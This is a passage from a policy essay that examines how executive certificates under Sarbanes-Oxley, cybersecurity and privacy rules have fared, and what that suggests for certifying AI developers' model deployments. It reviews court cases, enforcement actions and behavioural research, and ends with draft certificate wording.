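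Investors have argued that the certificate is enough to support that inference, because an officer who swore that she had reviewed the report and tested the controls either saw the problem or lied about checking. In *Garfield v. NDC Health Corp.* (2006), the Eleventh Circuit, another federal appeals court, rejected this argument. Every chief executive of a public company has to sign, so if signing were enough, investors could allege fraud whenever a company made an accounting error. The court held that a certificate counts as evidence only if the officer had reason to know or suspect that the accounts were wrong, for example because of glaring irregularities. Other appeals courts have agreed.

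The ruling makes sense, since a signature that nearly every officer gives is weak evidence of what any one of them knew. But the investors have a better argument about the controls than about the accounts. An officer who falsely certified that she had evaluated the controls made a false statement about her own conduct. To show this, investors need to know what she did in the 90 days before she signed, and the evidence is usually in documents they can't yet see.

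### What share prices revealed

Researchers have also studied the SEC order that produced Scrushy's sworn statement. In June 2002 the SEC told the leaders of 947 large companies to swear to their recent reports, in most cases by 14 August. If investors learned anything from the responses, share prices should have moved when a company certified or failed to.

*The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (Romano 2005) reviews two studies of whether certification affected share prices. Utpal Bhattacharya and colleagues compared companies that certified on time with those that didn't, and found no effect. Investors could already tell which companies wouldn't certify, since many were in well-known scandals or had recently corrected their accounts. Beverly Hirtle, of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, studied 42 bank holding companies, whose finances are hard for outsiders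 to judge, and found that the shares of those that certified early rose.

Romano warns against reading too much into either result. So few companies missed the deadline that Bhattacharya and colleagues could easily have failed to detect a real effect. Share prices had probably already adjusted, because investors had marked down companies with opaque accounts after Enron. Hirtle's result might have been a one-off.

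The two studies are easier to reconcile if the signal was how early a company certified. Almost every company certified by the deadline, so meeting it set nobody apart. A bank that certified weeks early did so by choice, when a bank with doubts about its books would have waited. HealthSouth's leaders certified in August, and investors who were reassured by that were wrong.

### Romano's criticism and the replies

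Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, thinks Congress passed the act in a panic, during a falling market and shortly before an election, and paid little attention to research. She points out that chief executives already had to sign annual reports and were already liable for knowingly filing fraudulent ones. The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977 already required companies to have adequate accounting controls. She therefore saw little evidence that the certificates justified their considerable cost, and suggested making them optional, so that companies such as banks could certify if it helped their investors.

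Investors might well learn more from an optional certificate than from a compulsory one, because a company that declined would stand out. But officers who didn't know about a fraud would sign as readily as anyone else. Companies with weak controls could also choose not to improve them, and those improvements may matter more than the signature.

In a 2007 reply, the law professors Robert Prentice and David Spence argued that Romano had read the evidence too selectively and that newer studies were more favorable to the act. Romano had herself acknowledged that the share-price studies can't show whether officers behave differently once they have to certify. In 2014, John Coates and Suraj Srinivasan reviewed more than 120 papers and concluded that financial reporting seemed to have improved after the act, but found only weak evidence that the act had caused the improvement.

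### Did companies stop manipulating their earnings?

*Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods* (Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys, 2008) examined two ways US companies could make profits look better, using data from 1987 to 2005. One is to use accruals, the accounting entries that assign revenue and costs to a different period from the one in which the cash moves. The researchers estimated what each company's accruals should have been, given its sales, assets and industry patterns, and treated any difference as a sign of manipulation. The other way is to change the business itself, for example by cutting research spending or offering discounts to bring sales forward.

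Manipulation through accruals rose steadily until 2002 and then fell significantly. Manipulation through business decisions had been falling but rose after 2002. Companies seem to have switched from the first method to the second.

The switch would make sense if officers had become more worried about what they were signing. A chief executive who cuts research to meet a profit target can truthfully certify the accounts, because the company really did spend less. Investors got more accurate figures, but some of the companies may have been run worse. A certificate about which AI models a company has "deployed" could similarly encourage the company to use its models in ways that the definition leaves out.

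Even the fall in accrual manipulation may have had little to do with the certificates. U.S. Congress' *Public Law 107-204* (2002) also set new rules on audit committees, banned improperly influencing auditors, created a public board to oversee auditors, and, in section 404, required management to assess the company's internal controls. For larger companies, an outside auditor has to give an opinion on those controls too. Around the same time, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed, prosecutors were charging executives, and investors were reading accounts more suspiciously. Accrual manipulation had also been unusually high just before the act, so it might have fallen anyway.

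Ideally, researchers would compare companies whose officers had to certify their accounts with similar companies whose officers didn't, but Congress extended the requirement to every public company within weeks. Lacey and colleagues instead tried a comparison with the 1977 act, which required companies to keep accurate books and adequate controls but didn't require executives to certify them. Lockheed, whose bribes had helped prompt that law, was involved in bribery again in the years that followed. This suggests that a duty on the company alone may not be enough, but it is one case and doesn't show that requiring executives to certify would have prevented the later bribery.

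Pozner, Mohliver and Moore studied companies that were temporarily exempt, for largely arbitrary reasons, from another key part of Sarbanes-Oxley. After announcing that they had to correct their earnings, the exempt companies became 45% more likely to replace their chief executives. The researchers' explanation is that meeting the stricter rules makes a company look legitimate, which reduces the pressure to act when something goes wrong. If certificates have the same effect, a false one could protect the executive who signed it even after the error comes out.

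### The fraud nobody found

Studies of known frauds don't show how many went undetected, and disputes over AI developers' statements have the same weakness. The collapse of the auditing firm Arthur Andersen offered a way to estimate the number of undetected frauds. All of its clients had to find new auditors in 2002, and those auditors, like investors and journalists, had good reason to examine the old accounts closely.

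*How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?*, by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, compares the frauds that came to light at large former clients of Arthur Andersen, which faced extra scrutiny after the auditor collapsed, with those at other large companies. If that scrutiny exposed nearly every fraud at the Andersen clients, the difference between the groups shows how much fraud normally goes undetected. The paper estimates that only about a third of frauds come to light, and that about 10% of large public companies are committing securities fraud in any given year, detected or not, with a likely range of 7% to 14%.

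The estimate would be too high if Andersen's clients had been more dishonest than other companies, though the three economists found no sign of that, and too low if the new auditors missed a lot of fraud. Most of the frauds began before executives had to certify accounts, so the figures can't show whether certification helped. But they do show that the small number of enforcement cases offers little reassurance.

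Nobody can find out what the signer knew about a fraud that stays hidden, but in the cases that surface, she usually seems to have known a good deal. Mark Beasley and colleagues examined 347 alleged accounting frauds from 1998 to 2007 for COSO, a group of American accounting bodies, and found that the SEC had named the chief executive, the finance chief or both in 89% of them. The true share could be lower, because the SEC may prefer cases in which it can blame someone senior. Still, false accounts often begin near the top, because executives' bonuses and the company's share price depend on the figures. An undisclosed AI deployment can instead begin with an engineer, a customer or a cloud partner, and the executive may gain nothing from it. The statement about controls is the part of section 302 most worth copying for such deployments, though the SEC has almost never brought a case over that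 statement alone.

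## How have certificates about security and privacy fared?

A claim that a company's computers are secure, or that its AI models are under control, is harder to check than a revenue figure, which an accountant can compare with invoices and detailed accounting rules. The standards for security and AI control are looser, and the facts can change whenever an engineer alters a setting. US authorities have collected certificates and formal assurances about cybersecurity and privacy for years, so there is some record of how well executives vouch for technical practice.

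### New York's yearly certificate

New York's Department of Financial Services (NYDFS) requires the banks, insurers and other firms it licenses to certify every year that they comply with its cybersecurity regulation. On NYDFS's original form, *Certification of Compliance with New York State Department of Financial Services*, the board or a senior officer certified that they had reviewed documents and opinions from staff and outside vendors "as necessary", and that the company's programme complied to the best of their knowledge. An officer could honestly certify both after reading a reassuring report from her staff.

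A company that knew of a gap in its compliance could not honestly file one of the first certificates. According to a guide on JD Supra, a firm could certify only if it met every requirement that applied to it. It didn't have to submit evidence, but it had to keep its supporting records for five years. According to National Law Review, one insurance agency filed no certificate for 2018 or 2019, improperly certified its compliance for 2020, and eventually paid $1.9 million for these and other violations.

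In early 2019 an employee of the lender Residential Mortgage fell for a phishing email, then approved four login requests that she knew she hadn't made. The company blocked the intruder, took no further action, and certified the following year that it had complied throughout 2019, according to Crowell & Moring's *Recent Cyber Incidents Likely to Expose Lacking Substance in Risk Assessments*. The certificate came from the chief information security officer, according to Jones Day's *New York Department of Financial Services Imposes Penalty and Consent Order* (2021). The department found the breach in a routine examination, and the company paid $1.5 million.

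A month later another company agreed to pay $3 million. The law firm Alston & Bird describes this as the first announced order to fault a company specifically for a false annual certificate. The company had allegedly failed to set up multi-factor authentication properly (a second proof of identity, such as a code, on top of a password). It had also reported two security incidents to other regulators but not to NYDFS, so those regulators already had some of the evidence against its certificate.

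Healthplex, a dental insurance company, discovered a breach in November 2021 but didn't report it until April 2022, although the rule required a report within 72 hours. Its email system had no multi-factor authentication for people logging in from outside. According to Pillsbury, the company had improperly certified its compliance for each year from 2018 to 2021. It would normally have signed the 2021 certificate in 2022, after discovering the breach. Healthplex paid $2 million and had to hire an independent auditor to check its authentication.

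In all four cases the company paid, and the orders did not fine the person who signed.

NYDFS changed the certificate in 2023. The company's highest-ranking executive and its security chief now both have to sign it, as BakerHostetler's *Are You Ready for It* explains. A company that falls short can file an acknowledgment of noncompliance instead. The acknowledgment must list every section of the regulation that the company hasn't materially complied with, describe how far it falls short, and either give a timetable for fixing the problems or confirm that they are fixed.

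The second signature should help most at a large bank, where the chief executive may know little about authentication and the security chief knows a lot. It may add nothing at a small firm, where one person may hold both roles. Big I New York's *The Cybersecurity Certification of Compliance Has Changed*, written for the trade group's insurance agents, says that such a person signs in both places.

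It is too early to tell whether the new certificates are more accurate. The false ones described here all predate the change, and NYDFS found several of them years after companies had signed them. The department still seems to depend heavily on companies reporting their own breaches. It began investigating Order Express, a small firm it fined $250,000, after the company reported an incident, according to Data Protection Report's *NYDFS levies $250,000 fine on licensee for inadequate cyber risk assessment* (2026).

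### Contractors and the employees who sued them

Federal contractors who misrepresent their cybersecurity can be sued under the False Claims Act, which covers reckless statements as well as knowing ones. Employees can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of any money recovered.

The Department of Defense makes many contractors score their own systems against 110 security requirements from NIST, the federal standards agency. In December 2020 Georgia Tech reported a score of 98 out of a possible 110 for its whole campus. The government later alleged that the campus had no single computer system that such a score could describe. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Files Suit Against the Georgia Institute of Technology*, the 98 was for a "fictitious" environment that no actual research used.

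One laboratory doing sensitive cyber-defence research for the military allegedly ran no antivirus software until December 2021. The university had approved this, against its own policy, to satisfy the professor in charge. The complaint describes "star researchers" who brought in large contracts and got their way when they found the security rules troublesome. The compliance staff expected their superiors to overrule them.

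Two senior members of that compliance team, Christopher Craig and Kyle Koza, sued in July 2022. The university's research corporation settled for $875,000 in September 2025, and the two men's share was $201,250, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Georgia Tech Research Corporation Agrees to Pay $875,000*. Georgia Tech told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that the government had mischaracterized its commitment to cybersecurity (*Georgia Tech settles federal lawsuit after alleged cybersecurity violations*, 2025). Report on Research Compliance's *GA Tech ‘Worked Hard to Educate’ DOJ* (2025) noted that the payment was small compared with earlier settlements of this kind. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* covers only the institution and expressly leaves open any liability of individuals.

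Illumina, which makes machines for reading DNA, paid $9.8 million in 2025 to resolve allegations that it sold government agencies machines with vulnerable software and falsely claimed the software met international and NIST standards (U.S. Department of Justice, *Illumina Inc. to Pay $9.8M to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations*). Erica Lenore, a former director at Illumina, brought the case. She had raised concerns about product security, and the company eventually let her go (News From The States, *Whistleblower who said biotech manufacturer defrauded federal agencies settles lawsuit*).

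The Raytheon case was more about asking for payment while breaking the contract's security rules than about a certificate. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Raytheon Companies and Nightwing Group to Pay $8.4M*, the government alleged that the company had used an internal system with no security plan for work on 29 defence contracts. SecurityWeek reports that Raytheon told its government customers about the problem in 2020 and replaced the system. Branson Kenneth Fowler, a former director of engineering, sued the following year. His suit led to the $8.4 million settlement, though the government already knew about the problem.

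All three cases ended without any finding or admission of liability. The employees who sued were close to the technical work and received between 18% and 23% of the money, which is a strong incentive to come forward. But the known cases come from organisations where someone who knew the facts was willing to sue. A contractor with more loyal or more frightened staff could still have a false score on file.

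### The secure-software form

After the SolarWinds attack, which reached federal agencies, the White House decided that companies selling software to the government should vouch for how they write it. Under the *Secure Software Development Attestation Form Instructions* (2024) from CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, the chief executive or an employee with authority to bind the company attests that "to the best of my knowledge" the company "presently makes consistent use" of a list of practices.

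Earlier drafts of CISA's self-attestation form for secure software development required the chief executive or chief operating officer to sign. After industry groups commented, CISA let a designee sign, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *CISA Finalizes Secure Software Development Self-Attestation Form*.

Some items on the list were definite, such as running a programme for outsiders to report vulnerabilities, but others would be hard to violate. The company had to make "a good-faith effort" to keep its sources of code trustworthy, track where its code came from "to the greatest extent feasible", and encrypt sensitive data "to the extent practicable and based on risk". The executive also attested only "to the best of my knowledge", so her attestation to these vaguer items would be false only if she knew that the company was not even making an effort.

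CISA estimated that the form would take 3 hours and 20 minutes to complete, including the time to gather the data. One form could cover everything a company sold. An executive at a large software company could hardly investigate its development practices in that time, so she would have to rely on what her staff already believed.

The form had some better features. Instead of signing, a company could attach an assessment by an approved outside assessor. If it couldn't attest to a practice, it could say so and submit a plan to fix the problem, and the agency could ask for permission to keep using the software. The company also promised to notify agencies if it stopped following the practices, so the attestation did not simply go out of date.

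CISA warned that a wilfully false answer might be a crime under the False Statements Act. Nobody appears to have been prosecuted or fined for giving one.

The requirement lasted less than two years after CISA finished the form. The director of the White House budget office cancelled it on 23 January in *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (Vought, 2026). He called the process "unproven and burdensome" and said it put compliance ahead of real investment in security. Agencies may still use the form.

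It seems fairer to call the software security attestation form unproven than burdensome. No one seems to have measured whether it made software safer, but Steve Lipner, who runs the industry group SAFECode, didn't find it especially burdensome. His main complaint in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation* was that it covered only some of the practices NIST recommends. An industry critic quoted by Federal News Network in 2024 objected that the form told agencies almost nothing specific about a company's security. Signed forms would have given an agency little basis for telling careful companies from the others.

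### Mark Zuckerberg's certificate

In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had broken its 2012 privacy order, and accepted a new 20-year order. FTC's *Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty, Monetary Judgment, and Injunctive Relief* (2019) names Zuckerberg as the signer for as long as he runs the company. He and the company's compliance officers must certify every quarter that its privacy programme complies "in all material respects" and that the company is "not aware of any material noncompliance" that it hasn't corrected or disclosed. An annual certificate covers the whole order. A false certificate exposes them to individual civil and criminal penalties, according to the FTC (2019).

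The order also limits what Zuckerberg must review. He is to rely "solely" on his personal knowledge, on sub-certifications from the staff who run the programme, and on certain reports. For the quarterly privacy review he needs to read only the summaries, while the compliance officers must consider the material issues the review identifies. He can therefore follow the order and still sign a false certificate if the staff who sign the sub-certifications are mistaken and the summaries omit the problem.

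The order also requires an outside assessor to examine Facebook's privacy programme every two years, and no finding may "rely primarily" on what the company's managers assert or attest.

In May 2023 the FTC alleged that Facebook, by then called Meta, had violated the new order. The assessor had found several gaps and weaknesses in the privacy programme, which the FTC considered a substantial risk to the public. The FTC also alleged that some app developers had kept access to users' data until mid-2020, after Facebook had promised to cut it off, and that children using Messenger Kids could sometimes talk to people their parents hadn't approved.

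None of this shows that Zuckerberg signed anything false. The alleged problems with app developers and Messenger Kids were over by the time the certificates were first due, after the order's first anniversary in 2021, so only the gaps in the programme could have made a certificate wrong. The FTC's announcement doesn't mention the certificates, and Wilson Sonsini's *Round Three* (2023) notes that heavy redactions hide what the assessor found.

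Meta's lawyer told the FTC (2024) at a hearing that the company "vigorously" disputes the allegations. Meta also argues that the agency has no power to rewrite the order, and that dispute was still in court in April 2026, according to MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta's renewed attempt* (2026). So the public can't tell whether several years of executive certificates were accurate.

### SolarWinds: the website and the internal messages

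In October 2023, almost three years after SolarWinds discovered a cyberattack, the SEC sued the company and its chief information security officer, Timothy Brown. The SEC contrasted a statement on the company's website about its security practices with internal messages and presentations in which staff described weaknesses. *SEC Enforcement* (2025), a post on TheCorporateCounsel.net, notes that charging a security chief was unusual. The web page was not a signed certificate, but SB 53 now covers the same kind of public assurance when an AI developer writes about catastrophic risk.

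In July 2024 a federal judge dismissed most of the case. He let a narrow set of fraud claims about the company's security disclosures go forward, according to Parker Poe's *Key Takeaways for Companies After SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark SolarWinds Enforcement Action* (2025). A year later the two sides told the court that they had agreed to settle, but on 20 November 2025 the SEC dropped the case for good. SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) gives no reason beyond the agency's "discretion" and adds that the decision doesn't necessarily reflect its position on other cases. The shareholders' suit against the directors had already failed on other grounds, so no court decided whether the website's claims were false or what Brown knew.

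According to American Banker's *SolarWinds and CISO cleared as SEC dismisses lawsuit*, industry leaders feared that the SEC would turn honest internal risk assessments into evidence against the people who wrote them, and that security staff would stop writing problems down. The same concern applies to AI. If staff stopped recording problems, the executives who sign certificates would learn less, and more of them would unknowingly sign false ones.

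The worry is reasonable, but the internal messages were a problem only because the website was more flattering. A company can also remove the contradiction by making its public statement more modest. If staff stop recording weaknesses instead, the public statement stays just as wrong and becomes harder to correct.

### What exposed the false statements

| Statement | What brought the problem to light | Result |
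| --- | --- | --- |
| Residential Mortgage's certificate for 2019 | A routine examination by NYDFS | $1.5 million penalty |
| Healthplex's certificates for 2018 to 2021 | A breach, which the company reported months late | $2 million penalty |
| Georgia Tech's score of 98 | Two members of its own compliance team | $875,000 settlement, no admission |
| Illumina's claim to meet security standards | A former director | $9.8 million settlement, no finding of liability |
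| Secure-software forms | No known exposure | Requirement cancelled |
| Zuckerberg's privacy certificates | An assessor found gaps in the programme, but there is no public finding that a certificate was false | Dispute continues |
| SolarWinds' security statement | A cyberattack, then internal messages | SEC dropped the case |

In none of these cases did somebody spot the falsehood by reading the statement. Healthplex's certificates looked like everyone else's for four years.

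Hackers exposed some of these statements by accident. A missing safeguard makes a break-in easier, and after a break-in the company usually has to tell a regulator, who can then review the old certificates. An undisclosed AI deployment, however, may have no victim. If a former partner is still running a withdrawn model and is happy with it, neither the partner nor its customers have reason to complain. Some AI incidents resemble break-ins, and it was Hugging Face that warned OpenAI about its agents, but a regulator who waits for incidents will mostly learn about the deployments that go wrong.

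Employees are a more promising source, because an engineer had to set up the deployment and is in much the same position as Fowler or Lenore. But the False Claims Act rewards employees only when the false statement helped to get or keep government money. It could apply to a developer that misdescribes a model it sells to a federal agency, but it wouldn't normally apply to a false statement in a transparency report under SB 53, since California isn't paying for anything.

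The bigger difference is the standard executives certify against. NYDFS could prove Healthplex's certificates wrong because its regulation requires multi-factor authentication, which the company's email system lacked. Illumina's alleged claim to meet NIST's standards was testable because NIST had published them. AI developers mostly certify against safety frameworks they wrote themselves, and there is no accepted list of requirements for keeping a model under control. A regulator could make executives attest that their safeguards are "adequate", but two competent engineers could disagree about whether that was true, and the result would probably resemble the secure-software form.

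This problem affects statements about deployment less than statements about safety. Asking whether a model is running at a particular hospital is similar to asking whether an email system requires a second proof of identity. The parties have to agree on what counts as "running", but not on a theory of AI risk.

Georgia Tech's score suggests that a good standard isn't enough to make an attestation reliable. The university used the same 110 requirements as other defence contractors, and the alleged falsehood was about what it had measured. An AI developer could make the same mistake without inventing anything. If an executive certifies that "Claude" has certain safeguards, but her staff have checked the public version and not the Pentagon's, her statement accurately describes only the public version, which some of her readers don't use.

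## What makes a certificate hard to sign in ignorance?

Some executives don't know what their companies have deployed because nobody told them, and others because they preferred not to ask. Experiments suggest that this preference is common and that signing makes people only slightly more honest. Signing can't make them better informed, so a useful certificate has to make the signer look for the facts.

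### People who would rather not know

In *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) asked people to choose between two ways of splitting money with a stranger. Option A paid the chooser $6 and the stranger $1, while option B paid each $5. When choosers could see all the amounts, 74% took option B.

Other choosers could see only their own payments. They knew there was an even chance that the stranger's payments were reversed, in which case option A was better for both people. They could find out by clicking a button, which was free. Spiekermann (2013), in *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room*, reports that 44% didn't click, and that 86% of those took the $6. When option A did hurt the stranger, 37% of choosers took the fair option, half the earlier rate.

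Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, tested whether people didn't look simply because they couldn't be bothered to click. In their study of 54 students, half of them choosers, they replaced the button with two paper folders, so that looking and not looking took the same effort. Even the experimenters couldn't tell who had chosen what. About half of the choosers (53%) still opened the folder that hid the stranger's payments, and everyone who did took the $6.

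*Ignorance by Choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) pooled 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants in experiments of this kind. About 40% of participants avoided information they could easily have had. Altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when participants could choose whether to get the information than when the experimenters gave it to them.

Not all of these people were looking for an excuse. In *Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making*, tho Pesch, Baumert and Fiedler (2026) had 878 people make several such decisions, some involving their own money and some only dividing money between charities. When their own money was at stake, 23% chose not to look. But 13% didn't look even when they had nothing to gain and one option was plainly better. Of those who stayed ignorant when their own money was at stake, only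 about a fifth behaved like people seeking an excuse to be selfish, and a third never looked in any of the situations, which seems more like inattention.

A penalty for avoiding the facts may deter an executive who wants an excuse, but it won't do much about one who isn't paying attention. Putting the facts in front of the signer should help with both. Vu similarly recommends making the ethical option the default instead of moralising, because moralising may make people more inclined to look away. That idea still needs testing.

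An executive with lawyers is in a different position from a student with a folder. Checking a large company's deployments can take weeks of staff time, so she has more reason to avoid it. But she may later have to explain herself under oath, and her lawyers may insist on a search before she signs, or find wording that makes one unnecessary. *No Moral Wiggle Room in an Experimental Corruption Game* also did not find the effect in decisions about bribes. We can therefore infer little from the 40% figure about how many executives avoid checking, but it would be unwise to assume that they check whenever they can.

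### Does signing make people honest?

A 2012 paper by Lisa Shu and colleagues suggested that people report more honestly if they sign a form at the top, before filling it in, instead of at the bottom. The evidence came from two small laboratory experiments and a study of 13,488 customers of a car insurer. Customers who signed at the top reported driving about 2,400 more miles than those who signed at the bottom. Governments around the world tried to apply the idea.

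The finding didn't hold up. Kristal, Whillans and colleagues (2020), in *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty*, ran six new studies with 5,794 participants, and moving the signature made no difference. One study closely repeated an original experiment with 1,235 people instead of 101. All five of the original researchers co-wrote the new paper. They pointed out that the two groups of drivers had differed by about 15,000 miles before the insurance study began, a gap that random assignment would be extremely unlikely to produce. *Clusterfake*, a post on Data Colada, a blog that scrutinises published research, says that the insurance data were fabricated and that its writers don't know for sure who did it. The journal has retracted the 2012 paper.

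Those studies mainly tested where to sign, not whether signing helps at all. The statement in the original experiments was also weak, because participants declared the form correct "to the best of my knowledge and belief".

*I Solemnly Swear I'm Up To Good* (Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues, 2024) compared the wording of 21 oaths in a much larger trial. The 21,506 participants, in Britain and the United States, earned a little money by sorting numbers and then reported their income, which the researchers taxed at 35% for charity. Some participants took no oath, and the rest saw one of the 21. Among those who took no oath, 31.3% under-reported their income.

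| Oath | Share who under-reported |
| --- | --- |
| None | 31.3% |
| Plain promise to give honest information | 27.5% |
| Same promise, sworn "upon my honor" | 28.1% |
| Plain promise, plus a statement that misreporting is forbidden | 21.5% |
| Promise to be honest "when reporting my final income from the sorting task" | 18.5% |

The most effective oath named the exact thing people might lie about. It raised the share of income that people reported by an estimated 8.5 percentage points, or 7.4 after a correction for the tendency of a large trial to overstate its best result. Swearing on one's honour did no better than the plain promise. But after the researchers adjusted for the number of comparisons, none of the 20 other oaths was reliably better than the plain promise, so specific wording plausibly helps, but this is not firmly established.

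Other studies suggest that honesty oaths have modest effects. In *Can We Commit Future Managers to Honesty?*, offering future managers a truth-telling oath reduced dishonest messages from 56% to 41%, though the statistical evidence was weak. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* found a small improvement across seven studies, but in one of them the oath made people less honest.

These results are hard to apply to executives. A participant in the tax game who reported no income gained about 17 pence on average. An executive may have a contract or a bonus at stake, and she already faces legal penalties for lying, so an oath might add little.

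A bigger problem is that everyone in the tax game knew the truth, since the researchers reminded them of their income on the previous page, so the oath could reduce only lying. The best oath cut dishonesty by about two fifths. If it did the same in the earlier example of 1,000 companies, lying would fall from 10% to 6%, but the share of signed certificates that are false would fall only from 13.8% to 13.5%.

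### Three versions of one certificate

Suppose an AI developer has withdrawn a model, Model X, because of a safety problem, and a regulator wants the chief executive to certify that nobody outside the company is still using it. She could sign a single sentence:

> To my knowledge, no organisation outside the company is using Model X.

Or she could describe an inquiry:

> After reasonable inquiry, I know of no organisation outside the company that is using Model X. I asked the heads of sales and partnerships whether they knew of any. The infrastructure team searched the access logs on our own servers from 1 September to 30 November 2026 and found no outside use.

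Or she could certify an inventory:

> The attached list shows every outside organisation with permission to use our models at noon on 30 November 2026, and which models each can use. None has permission to use Model X, and I know of no outside use of it. Staff compiled the list from our permissions register, contracts, billing records and access logs since 1 September. We have no access to usage records from classified networks, so I do not know whether anyone is using Model X there. The heads of infrastructure, sales and partnerships have signed the attached statements about the records they control, listing any exceptions. I have read all three. I have not asked anyone to keep relevant information from me. If anyone at the company learns that this certificate is wrong, the company will correct it within five business days.

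In fact, a former partner that makes hospital software is still running Model X through a cloud company, because nobody cancelled its permission, which is still in the developer's register. The developer's chief executive could be in one of three situations. In the first, she has heard nothing about it and has no reason for suspicion, because only an engineer has noticed. In the second, the head of partnerships knows about the permission but hasn't told her, because last year she told her managers not to bring her problems with partners. In the third, she has read an email about it.

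| Signer | "To my knowledge" | Inquiry described | Dated inventory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unaware, no cause for suspicion | Signs truthfully | Signs truthfully, but a reader can see that nobody checked the cloud company | Finds the software maker on the list before signing |
| Asked not to be told | Signs truthfully | Must ask the head of partnerships, or lie about having asked | Must withdraw her instruction and read his exceptions, or lie about her own conduct |
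| Knew | Lies, and the email may be the only proof | Lies, with the same problem of proof | Must also falsify the list, leaving a mismatch with the register |
| What still escapes | Anything she hasn't heard about | Anything outside the records searched that the two managers don't know or won't mention | Use that left no record, or a lie that everyone involved agrees to tell |

The simplest version of the certificate is false only if the chief executive knows about the partner. A chief executive who asked not to be told probably isn't willfully blind either, because she never suspected this particular deployment.

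Describing the inquiry makes the biggest difference to her. Spiekermann argues that people have "obligations of inquiry" when they can easily find out something that matters morally. The second certificate makes her state what she did to meet that obligation. It does less for an executive who had no cause for suspicion, who can search honestly and still look in the wrong place. But the description at least lets the regulator ask about what it left out, as a reader could have done with Anthropic's first search for break-ins by Claude.

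The certificate has to include the words "I know of no" even if it also describes the search in detail. If it stated only that a search had found nothing, the executive who had read the email could order a search of the company's own servers, knowing it would miss the cloud company, and sign without stating anything false. Pentalpha used its patent lawyer in much the same way.

The inventory helps an executive who doesn't know what has been deployed, because it starts from what outsiders can use rather than what someone happened to notice. The sentence about not having asked anyone to withhold information is meant for an executive who has asked for that. Like the control clauses in section 302, it makes her vouch for how information reaches her.

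The list is only as reliable as the register behind it. If an engineer had given the software maker a copy of Model X without recording it, the unaware executive could have signed all three versions in good faith. A large developer also has too many customers for its chief executive to read every line, so she would have to focus on the exceptions and on what had changed since the last certificate. Even that may not be worth the effort for most models, but it makes more sense for withdrawn models and for those that only a few approved customers are supposed to have.

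The five days allowed for correcting an error begin when anyone at the company learns of it. If they began only when the chief executive learned of it, she would again benefit from not knowing. But she can't correct an error that an engineer has kept to himself, so it would be fairer to penalise the company for a late correction, and her only if she had delayed it. The penalty should also be much smaller for an error the company corrects promptly than for one that someone else exposes, because otherwise a company that finds a mistake has a reason to hope that nobody else will.

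### Will the subordinates take the blame?

A chief executive can use sub-certifications in court as evidence that he relied on his subordinates. Richard Scrushy, HealthSouth's chief executive, argued at his criminal trial that he had relied on his, and the jury acquitted him. An AI developer's head of partnerships might reasonably fear that he is being asked to sign to protect his boss, even though the HealthSouth finance chiefs who had pleaded guilty weren't innocent scapegoats.

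A manager who gives the chief executive a statement to support her certificate is most at risk when he has to vouch for things he doesn't control. He can answer for the contracts and permissions his team manages, but he shouldn't have to certify that "no unauthorised use exists". He also needs to be able to list exceptions and keep a copy of what he sent. If he reports that a hospital software maker still has access and the chief executive signs anyway, his statement protects him and is evidence against her.

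A form with room for exceptions doesn't help a manager who is too frightened to write one down. Georgia Tech's compliance staff expected their superiors to overrule them, and such a form wouldn't have changed that. It would have recorded who overruled whom, if the staff had dared to fill it in.

The chief executive must therefore certify more than that she received the statements. In the inventory version, she certifies that she has read them and hasn't told anyone to keep quiet. Facebook's privacy order is weaker on this point, because Mark Zuckerberg can comply without looking beyond what his staff report to him.

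### Will companies say less and keep fewer records?

A ban on false statements gives a company a reason to stay quiet, because it can't be wrong about something it never mentions. Personal certificates could strengthen that reason, because the executive who approves a blog post about safety may also have to certify it. Companies seem to have adapted to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act by making their profits look better in ways that left the accounts accurate. Some AI developers have already weakened their safety frameworks, though not necessarily from fear of liability.

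The best reply is for the regulator to write the questions. If every developer has to report who can use each withdrawn model, a developer that leaves the answer blank stands out. Executives could still become more guarded in interviews, which would be a loss. Limiting personal certificates to a short list of facts, and leaving voluntary statements to the ordinary law on deception, should reduce that loss.

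A more serious problem is that developers may respond by destroying records or never creating them. A developer that keeps its access logs for only a week can search all of them in good faith and find nothing. Requiring the signer to name the records searched and the dates they cover would reveal this. The rule could also set a minimum retention period for a few basic records, such as who has permission to use which model. It shouldn't require companies to store every customer's prompts, because some customers have good reasons to refuse.

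The SolarWinds case raised a related fear, that staff would stop writing candid notes about weaknesses. This would have little effect on an inventory of permissions, since software can create most of the entries automatically. But sub-certifications depend on candour, and people may report fewer exceptions if each one leads to an investigation. The evidence for this is mostly predictions from people in the industry, so the size of the effect is unclear.

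### The value of "not known"

An executive who can only answer "yes" or "no" will sometimes guess. Letting her answer "not known" distinguishes companies that have checked from those that can't check. New York's banks and insurers can already file an acknowledgment of noncompliance instead of a certificate.

An experiment with managers offers some support for giving signers a choice. Davidson and Stevens (2013), in *Can a Code of Ethics Improve Manager Behavior and Investor Confidence?*, studied how much managers returned to investors. A code of ethics improved the managers' behaviour only when they could choose whether to certify publicly that they would follow it. Without that choice, investors lost confidence over time because they had expected better behaviour. The managers were promising future conduct rather than reporting facts, so the parallel with executive attestations is loose.

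Among the 1,000 companies, 128 of the 928 signed certificates were originally false (13.8%). Suppose that half of the 120 unaware executives now write "not known", because they realise that their records are poor, and so do a quarter of the 800 whose companies have nothing to disclose. That leaves 668 unqualified certificates, of which 68 are false (10.2%). The regulator also has a list of 260 companies that can't answer, which are the obvious places to look first because 60 of them (23%) have an undisclosed deployment.

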